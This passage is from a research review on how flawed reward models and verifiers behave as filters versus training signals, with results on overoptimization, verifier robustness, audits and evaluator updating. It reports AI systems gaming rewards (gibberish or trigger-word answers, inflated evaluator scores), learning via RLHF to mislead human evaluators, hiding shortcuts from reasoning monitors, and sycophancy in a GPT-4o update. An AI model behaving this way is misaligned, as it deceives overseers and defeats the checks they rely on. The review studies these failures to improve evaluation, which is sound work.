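*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a limit that applies to both filtering and training. The proof assumes that the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. A system that stays within *K* nats of a generator whose outputs don't depend on true value can then gain at most σ√(2*K*) on average. For picking the best of four answers, the limit is 1.13 standard deviations. A perfect evaluator would gain 1.03, so best-of-n comes close to the most any method could gain at the same distance from the generator.

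### What the 2022 experiment found

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the same reward models as filters and as training signals. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model in such experiments is usually much larger than the proxies because human preferences, which it stands in for, are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

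Gao and colleagues then used the proxies either to pick among a generator's answers or to train it, and tracked the gold score. In both roles, the gold score rose at first and later fell, which they call overoptimization. Two curves fitted the results, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence:

- Best-of-n: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

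The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means overoptimization sets in sooner. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using at most 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

According to these curves, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Training therefore looks gentler, because the score declines more slowly after the peak.

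Gao and colleagues point out that that comparison is misleading because the two methods use KL divergence very differently. Best-of-n changes only how often high-scoring answers appear, while training also changes the generator in ways unrelated to the score. Those changes increase the divergence without helping or harming the result. Per nat, reinforcement learning improved and damaged the gold score more slowly than best-of-n did.

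When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Early in training, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher than that of best-of-n. If training had stopped at that peak, reinforcement learning would have made better use of the same flawed reward model. But a developer needs the gold score to find the peak, and one who could use the gold model freely would not need a proxy.

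Cost also limits how much damage best-of-n can do. Its divergence from the original generator grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion answers per prompt. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A team can therefore go far past the peak by letting a training run continue, but would usually run out of money before getting that far with best-of-n.

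If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of every rise in the proxy score would reflect real improvement, as in the winner's curse, and the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model would keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

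In one comparison, a stronger generator did not exploit the reward model more than a weaker one. The generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from the proxy than the one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, both from the GPT-3 family, and thought the models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that can.

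### Picking and reweighting

Aouad and colleagues repeated the comparison with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In their theory, a proxy that has learned from *M* comparisons can increase true value by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)), where *p* is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. This limit holds however far the system moves from the original generator. Past a certain distance, the proxy provides no more information about true value, and further optimization follows the proxy's errors.

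They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. The best gold score that each proxy achieved rose almost exactly in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Increasing *M* 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log *M*) by only 40%.

The same pattern appeared with best-of-n and with a stand-in for training called exponential tilting, which gives each answer a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy score. For the smallest proxy, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation with best-of-n and 99.1% with tilting. Tilting has the same mathematical form as the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but here it only reweighted a fixed set of answers, without training a generator.

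If training only made some existing answers more common, it would probably be about as vulnerable to an evaluator's errors as a filter is. But a habit that the reward model overrates on one prompt can spread to all the others, and each update starts from a generator that earlier updates have already changed. As a result, training can make common the kinds of answer that the original generator almost never wrote. In a filter, the evaluator's errors on those answers would barely have mattered.

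### More accurate verifiers can be worse rewards

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers first on a fixed set of mathematical answers and then as rewards. A rule-based checker examined each answer, and a language model reconsidered the ones the checker rejected. They tried a 1.5-billion-parameter model in this second role, both as released and after fine-tuning it to verify answers. The table gives precision and true positive rate (TPR) on the answers the checker rejected, and Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks after training with each combination.

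| Second verifier | Precision | TPR | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| 1.5B model as released | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

Fine-tuning improved the verifier on both measures, so the fine-tuned version would have been the better filter for ordinary answers. Used as a reward, it lost most of the benefit of having a second verifier. The scores understate the damage because they come from each run's best checkpoint. After about 450 training iterations, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards rose sharply while those from an oracle, GPT-4o, did not, and training later collapsed. The generator had learned to earn rewards by answering with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with a long string of gibberish.

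The fixed test missed this flaw because its answers were models' attempts to solve the problems, and such attempts are seldom just a lone brace. Training made these answers common, whereas a filter would rarely receive one, although the chance grows with the number of answers it picks from.

Huang and colleagues then attacked the verifiers with 13 kinds of fake answer. Answers with misleading openings, such as an assurance that the answer is correct, got past the released verifier 21.7% of the time and the fine-tuned one 35.0%. But vulnerability to attack didn't reliably predict how training turned out either. The released verifier accepted lone symbols 23.6% of the time, yet the generator never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that the generator was too weak to find it, in which case a stronger one might have.

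xVerify-3B, a verifier that outputs only a verdict with no written reasoning, was much harder to fool. It wrongly accepted about 1% or fewer of the fake answers in each of the main categories. During training with it, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's. Written reasoning may give a misleading answer more opportunity to influence the verdict.

Higher accuracy can also bring little benefit even when nothing goes wrong. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported in *xVerify* that their verifiers were right about 97% of the time on a mixed set of questions, compared with 66% for Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker. But Gupta and Joshi reported that xVerify was only 0.8 points better than Math-Verify as a reward.

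The gain was small partly because much of the difference in accuracy came from multiple-choice and classification questions, which Math-Verify handles poorly. On mathematics, the figures were about 96% and 87%. Another reason is that Math-Verify errs mostly by rejecting correct answers, and Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with it learned to avoid this by putting their final answers in a box. When Math-Verify is only a filter, the generator is fixed and will keep writing answers that the checker can't read.

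Accuracy matters more when answers are hard to check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with three verifiers on two sets of problems. The choice of verifier made more difference on the set with harder-to-check answers, where a strong language-model verifier was especially valuable. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it had started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. They also cite a judge that worked through a checklist and trained better models than specialised reward models did, although it was less accurate on a standard test. Accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a rough guide to how well a verifier will work as a reward, and a poor way to choose between two good verifiers.

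The effect of a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, depends heavily on how it is used. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used one as the reward for whole solutions. Training collapsed for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%. The study avoided this problem by using the process reward model only when every answer in a group had failed the ordinary check. The scores then ranked only failed answers, so they could never place a wrong answer above a right one.

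### Better tests for code

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examined test suites for programming problems. Its suite, HardTests, includes inputs designed to break slow or carelessly written programs. Among programs written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 79% of those that passed HardTests were correct, compared with 61% of those that passed TACO, an older suite. HardTests also accepted more of the correct programs (92%, compared with 79% for TACO).

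He and colleagues then used the tests in two kinds of training. In the first, which they call rejection sampling, Qwen3-4B wrote five programs for each of about 5,000 problems, and they fine-tuned it on one program per problem. They compared training on programs that passed HardTests, programs that failed, and programs picked at random. In the second, reinforcement learning, they used either HardTests or TACO to decide which programs to reward. The table shows the percentage of 105 new problems each model solved.

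| Training | First attempt | Within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| Fine-tuned on passing programs | 36.0 | 60.0 |
| Fine-tuned on random programs | 32.8 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuned on failing programs | 34.0 | 54.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, TACO | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, HardTests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

The better test suite also worked better as a reward, particularly when the model had ten attempts. But small differences mean little, because each problem accounts for about one percentage point of the score, and fine-tuning on failing programs gave better first-attempt results than fine-tuning on random ones.

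The results can't show whether test quality matters more for filtering or for reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuning runs compare programs rated good and bad by a single test suite, while the reinforcement learning runs compare two suites. Fine-tuning on selected programs also changes the generator's weights, so it isn't a pure filter.

None of these studies ran the most direct comparison, which would test four versions of one system. The same flawed evaluator would train the generator in the first version, make the final pick in the second, do both in the third and neither in the fourth. An accurate evaluator would fill the remaining roles. The best evidence is therefore indirect, such as the estimate from Egashira and colleagues' calculations.

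### An inaccurate verifier that helped

The harm from a bad score also depends on how much the system relies on it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) trains models on questions without an answer key. It builds on a method in which the model writes 64 answers to a question, the most common one becomes the key, and training rewards the answers that match it. If the most common answer is wrong, training makes it even more common.

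Liao and colleagues added a verifier that translates the reasoning in each answer into a short Python program, runs it, and checks whether the result matches the answer. An answer that passes counts as several votes instead of one. This weighted vote beat the plain majority vote for all five models on all three mathematics benchmarks, and each model's average gain was between 1.5 and 2.9 points.

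Yet Gupta and Joshi report that only 25 to 39% of the answers the verifier passed were correct, and that results got worse when the system discarded every answer it rejected.

A verifier can do harm as a filter and still help when its approval only adds votes. Suppose 40 of 64 answers to a question are right and 10 share the same wrong result. The verifier passes one of the right answers and three of those 10. If only verified answers count, the wrong result wins by three votes to one. If every answer counts but verified ones get three votes each, the right result wins by 42 to 16. On a harder question, 20 answers are right and 22 share a wrong result, so a plain vote picks the wrong result. The verifier passes three of the right answers, one of the 22, and six other wrong answers that all differ. Only 30% of the answers it passes are right, but with the same extra votes the right result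 wins by 26 to 24.

When the verifier's score is used to weight votes, it can change the result of a close vote but can't overturn a large majority, whereas a strict filter can discard 40 correct votes and keep three incorrect ones.

### How training weakens later checks

Using a flawed evaluator as a filter usually leaves other checks as reliable as they were, but training on it can make them less reliable because it changes the kinds of mistakes that reach them. Suppose human reviewers accept 20% of ordinary wrong answers and 70% of wrong answers that are confidently argued. If 10% of the generator's wrong answers are confidently argued, the reviewers accept 25% of all wrong answers. If training on a judge that favors confident arguments raises that share to 80%, the reviewers accept 60%, even though their acceptance rate for each kind of answer hasn't changed.

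Wen and colleagues (2024) found an effect of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people a few minutes to judge a model's programs and its answers to questions about long passages, both before and after RLHF. The training made the model better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programs. A company that trained with RLHF and then relied on similar reviewers to approve the result would have weakened its own filter.

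Even a stronger evaluator may not be a safe final check. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that trained models with language-model judges and graded them with a separate gold judge. Training against judges that didn't reason before scoring led to ordinary reward hacking, which the gold judge could detect. Training against judges that did reason produced answers that also fooled the gold judge and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

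A later check is more useful if it applies a different standard. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge rewarded medical answers using rubrics, or lists of criteria. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. The share showed no such trend under a strong judge, so a check for scoring errors would have found nothing wrong. But judges who compared the answers without the rubrics preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Because the problem lay in the rubrics, only a check that didn't use them could reveal it.

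Training can also hide the evidence that a later check depends on. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would have seen fewer mentions of shortcuts and might have concluded that the model had improved.

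### When both stages failed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI said users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In the terms of the earlier examples, the new reward was differentially lenient toward agreement, which is easy for a language model to produce.

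Before the release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard automated evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

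The test with users was a weak check on a model trained partly to please users, because the same preference for agreement could raise both the reward and the test result. The expert testers applied a different standard and noticed a problem. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes, so it doesn't show how sycophantic the model would have been without the ratings. The release decision was a separate error, since OpenAI could have kept the previous version.

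## Where does a small amount of trustworthy checking help most?

OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with the GPT-4o update that its automated evaluations missed, but expert judgement costs too much to use at every step. A team with a limited supply of human reviews, untouched test items or oracle verdicts can use them to measure progress, choose the version to release, screen the candidates that the loop builds on, or correct the rewards in training. Some of these uses need a few dozen checks, others tens of thousands.

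### Auditing the reported gain

In Hu and Tang's main study, loops that compared instructions on 16 test items greatly overstated their gains. As an audit, Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the one in use after 19 rounds on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that the loop used to score candidates. The audit removed the average overstatement and cut the typical (root-mean-square) error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

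Most of the remaining error is due to chance. If exactly one of the two instructions is right on 20% of the items, the standard error of the measured gain over *n* items is about √(0.2/*n*), which is 5.6 percentage points for 64 items and 2.2 for 400. An audit of 64 items can therefore reveal a badly inflated report, but it can't distinguish a 3-point gain from no gain.

A loop can also correct its report without any new items by using the spread of its own scores to estimate how much of each accepted gain was luck. Across 151 runs with 16 items, this removed most of the average overstatement, but the average error in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Every candidate in a round is compared with the same current instruction on the same items, so an error in that instruction's score shifts all the measured gains by the same amount, and comparing candidates doesn't reveal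 the error.

The audit corrects the reported gain but doesn't improve the search, because its result isn't fed back into the loop. Suppose a loop reports a gain of 15 points and the audit finds a gain of 2. The team now has a better estimate of the gain, but the instruction is the same as before. Better rewrites that lost to an incumbent with a luckily high score are still rejected, and the model never wrote the ones that might have followed from them. If the team gave the audit items to the loop, the search might improve, but the scores on those items would soon be inflated too. The team can use the audit for a single decision, such as whether to release the new version, with little harm to the audit's accuracy.

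### Choosing between finished versions

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose between several versions of a customer-service system. A language-model judge scores every output at about $0.01 each, and a human review costs about $0.20. The aim is to find the best version with a chosen level of confidence at the lowest total cost.

If the judge's bias can differ between versions, no number of judge scores can guarantee that we choose the better one. Ao and colleagues prove this with two versions, A and B. The judge gives each version's outputs 0 half the time and 1 half the time. A's outputs have a true value of 0.2 when the judge gives them 0, and a true value of 1 when it gives them 1, so A's true average is 0.6. For B, the corresponding true values are 0 and 0.8, so its true average is 0.4. If the two versions' true values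 were swapped, B would be better but the judge's scores would be the same. Any rule based only on those scores must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

Human reviews can break the tie, but reviewing mainly the cases where the judge is unsure creates a new bias. Suppose the judge is confident about 800 of a version's 1,000 answers, of which 90% are right, and unsure about the other 200, of which 50% are right. The version's true accuracy is 82%. Reviewers check all the unsure answers and a random tenth of the confident ones. They find that 172 of the 280 answers they check are right, or 61%. More reviews under the same rule would give the same wrong figure.

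The correction is to weight each reviewed answer by the inverse of its chance of review. Each of the 80 confident answers then counts as ten, and the estimate becomes (100 + 720)/1,000, or 82%. Ao and colleagues apply the same weights to the judge's errors:

estimate = average of [*F* + (*A*/π)(*Y* − *F*)]

Here *F* is the judge's score, *Y* is the reviewer's score, π is the probability of review, and *A* is 1 if the output was reviewed and 0 if not. The judge's bias cancels out on average, and a more accurate judge reduces the number of reviews required for the estimate. The method works only if every output has some chance of review, including those the judge scores with high confidence, and the team records that chance.

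How much this saves is less clear. In a March 2026 version of the paper, Ao and colleagues simulated four options, with a review costing 20 times as much as a judge's score. When reviews went mostly to the cases where the judge's errors varied most, the total cost was the equivalent of 809 judge calls, compared with 1,552 when every case had the same chance of review. The November version uses more cautious confidence intervals. In one of its four-option experiments, the intervals were valid in all 1,000 runs, but no run had reached a decision after 2,000 rounds.

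The formula for the intervals helps explain this. If the minimum chance of review is 10%, a single reviewed error can count ten times, and the intervals are made wide enough to cover the worst case. With four options and a 95% guarantee, the interval for the judge's average error after 1,000 trials of an option still extends about 1.8 in each direction, even though the error can only be between −1 and 1.

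Checking is much more efficient when one label can score several versions at once. Ao and colleagues compared four versions of a system that sorts bank customers' queries, using two models with two prompts each. A label giving a query's correct category scores all four answers. The versions agreed on 338 of the 385 queries, and labels for those can't affect the ranking because all four versions are right or wrong together. The table shows the average number of labels needed, over 400 repeats, to find a version within one percentage point of the best. Each label costs 1 unit, and the total includes 15.4 units for generating the answers.

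| Queries that get labels | Labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 222 | 237 |
| Random queries on which the versions disagree | 28 | 43 |
| Disagreements chosen according to earlier results | 24 | 39 |

Leaving out the other 338 queries requires no statistical correction, because all four versions give the same answers to them, so they add zero to any difference in accuracy between versions. The 28 labels are enough to choose a version but not to measure its accuracy, since the shared answer could be wrong on some of the unlabelled queries. A team that also wants to report the chosen version's accuracy needs to label a random sample of those queries.

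### Demanding stronger evidence at each step

Making each rewrite harder to accept can also protect selection. PACE, a test that Shawn proposed in 2026, treats the comparison between a rewrite and the current instruction as a series of bets on the rewrite. As Hu and Tang describe it, the test's wealth rises by half at each item where only the rewrite is right and falls by half where only the current instruction is right. The loop accepts the rewrite once the wealth reaches 1/α times its starting value, which is 20 times for an α of 5%. If the rewrite is no better than the current instruction, wealth doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%, however often anyone looks at the result.

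This is a demanding standard for a small test. Even a rewrite that wins every disagreement needs eight wins to pass, but if the instructions disagree on 20% of items, a 16-item set has only about three disagreements. More items would only partly help, because wealth tends to shrink unless the rewrite wins more than 63% of the disagreements. At the same 20% rate, that is a real gain of about 5 points, so the test would often reject smaller improvements.

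Hu and Tang point out that PACE's guarantee covers one rewrite, chosen in advance and tested on fresh items. The guarantee does not hold for a loop that picks the best of four rewrites and then reuses its items. They included PACE among their acceptance rules and found that none of the stricter rules they tested reliably improved complete runs. Their pre-registered study used other rules, so the evidence against PACE itself is weaker. In that study, they also did not reproduce the decline in true accuracy that PACE addresses.

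### Inspecting candidates before they become parents

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, an evolutionary system in which coding agents improve programs. After the evaluator scores a new program, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that fail this check can't become parents of new programs. Reading the code can reveal a loophole in the evaluator that re-scoring archived solutions would miss, since re-scoring corrects only lucky scores.

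Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on a geometry problem, fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. They ran each version twice with a budget of 40 million tokens. In some versions, the agents could also search a database of past attempts. The table gives the best valid score from the two runs.

| Model and database | With inspection | Without inspection |
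|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, no database | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, database | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, no database | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, database | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

The paper's text says that inspection helped the larger model, but by this measure scores with inspection were the same in one comparison and lower in the other three. Inspection also used part of the token budget, and the larger model produced about a quarter fewer programs when inspection was included. Two runs per version are too few to show that inspection does harm.

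The larger model certainly exploited the evaluator. Without inspection, its top recorded scores were above 10 billion, and Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 after the search. The search still found valid programs as good as those from any other version, perhaps because it drew 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring programs. Rejecting any score above 3 during the search would have removed the false scores with very little computation. Inspection is more useful when a false score looks plausible, as with the evolved programs that secretly kept a language model's whole cache.

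The inspector flagged 8% of the larger model's programs without the database and 17% with it, but none of the smaller model's. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. The smaller model was also the inspector, so the counts may be inaccurate, but its uninspected runs produced no impossible scores either.

### Correcting rewards during training

Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasionally using an oracle could fix training with a faulty verifier. Their models wrote 256 answers at each of 500 steps. When the oracle was used at every tenth step, for 12,800 verdicts in total, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. On a plateau, the model learns only from the oracle's steps, so it improves slowly but in the right direction.

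Collapse was much harder to prevent. When the faulty verifier rewarded the word "python", using an oracle at every tenth step slowed the collapse only slightly, because the faulty verifier kept rewarding made-up program output in the nine steps between. Using the oracle at every second step, which took 64,000 verdicts, prevented it.

Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit. They learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, and the faulty verifier's false positive rate still rose to 1. The models became accurate, but the faulty verifier couldn't detect their remaining mistakes, so it would be useless as a filter afterwards.

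A smaller number of checks can be enough if they target the right problems. Gupta and Joshi describe studies in which a model trains on its own majority vote, with no answer key. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Wang and colleagues, in *When self-belief misleads* (2026), obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, this prevented collapse when the labels were targeted but not when they went to random problems.

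A label changes the reward only if the majority answer is wrong, which may explain the difference between random and targeted labels. Suppose the majority is wrong on 30 of 100 problems. Labeling 20 problems at random would correct about 6 of the wrong answers and leave about 24. If 16 of 20 targeted labels went to problems with a wrong majority, 14 would remain.

Gupta and Joshi describe another method that checks the majority answer with a formal proof before treating it as the correct answer in training. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers.

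The table compares the number of trusted checks in four of these experiments.

| Use | Trusted checks | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of a reported gain | 128 | Reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points |
| Choice between four versions | 28 | Found a version within a point of the best |
| Oracle at every tenth training step | 12,800 | Turned plateaus into delays |
| Oracle at every second training step | 64,000 | Prevented collapse, but the habit persisted |

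The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap has a general cause. The final choice is between a few fixed versions, so every check remains relevant until the decision. Training keeps producing new answers, so checking an old one provides little information about the next thousand. A team with a few hundred checks will therefore usually benefit most from using them at the end, to choose well and report accurately, although this can't supply good candidates that the generator never produced.

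With so few checks, the team would improve training more by looking for faults in the evaluator, because fixing one fault corrects every later verdict it would have affected. In a study of incomplete program tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, an audit of 16 sampled programs per task predicted where the tests would pass wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false passes. The repairs mainly made the reward more accurate, since the false passes had barely affected held-out accuracy.

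### Should the evaluator change during the loop?

A repair made before training may not last, because the generator can find new faults. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that approved answers containing certain short strings. Researchers fine-tuned it to reject the strings they had found. False acceptances fell from an average of 655 per training run to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused. But a new search found strings that fooled the repaired judges 9 to 31% of the time.

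That is an argument for updating the evaluator throughout the loop, but an argument for freezing it is that scores from different evaluators aren't comparable. Suppose candidate A scored 80 under the old evaluator, and a new one that is 10 points stricter gives candidate B 75. B would have scored 85 under the old evaluator, but the loop keeps A. An evaluator that learns from the loop's own output can also drift along with the generator, and its rising scores will look like progress.

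Few studies directly compare frozen and updated evaluators. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, the reward was a model's confidence in its own answers. The generator learned to exploit a frozen copy of the scorer near step 100, while a scorer that changed with the generator kept working for all 150 steps. However, this kind of reward collapsed in longer runs by other researchers.

In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system by Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, agents edit their own code, and some of them evaluate the others. The system freezes the evaluators between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it tests the current evaluator and newer ones on a fixed set of examples with known answers. A newer evaluator replaces the current one only if the lower confidence bound on its accuracy is higher than the current evaluator's.

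After a replacement, the system erases every score that the old evaluator gave. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a control experiment, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking. Because the system has to evaluate some candidates again after erasing scores, each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before. A search with 1,000 evaluations therefore has ten checkpoints, and the total amount of re-scoring grows in proportion to the length of the search instead of its square.

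The clearest gain was in writing scientific papers. Four automated reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the papers from an agent that had evolved alongside its evaluators, compared with 21.8% for one that had evolved under a fixed evaluator with a similar token budget. One of the four reviewers came from the system itself, but without it the averages are 42.0% and 25.7%. The panel had no human reviewers, so the papers may have become better or only more appealing to language models.

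On mathematical proofs, the advantage appeared only in a longer search. After 38 million tokens, the co-evolved agent scored 3.73 out of 7, the same score the fixed-evaluator agent had reached after 21.5 million. After 88 million, the co-evolved agent reached 4.33. A hand-built system scored lower, at 4.07, but produced more proofs that earned full marks. Iacob and colleagues describe these as early results from short runs.

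In this design, the trusted checks are the examples with known answers, and the system reuses them at every checkpoint. They stop the evaluators from drifting, but an evaluator that learned to recognise a quality missing from those examples would gain no advantage at a checkpoint. Iacob and colleagues partly solved this by also rewarding each new reviewer for rejecting the AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted. They did this because their early reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The known examples kept each new reviewer from simply rejecting everything.
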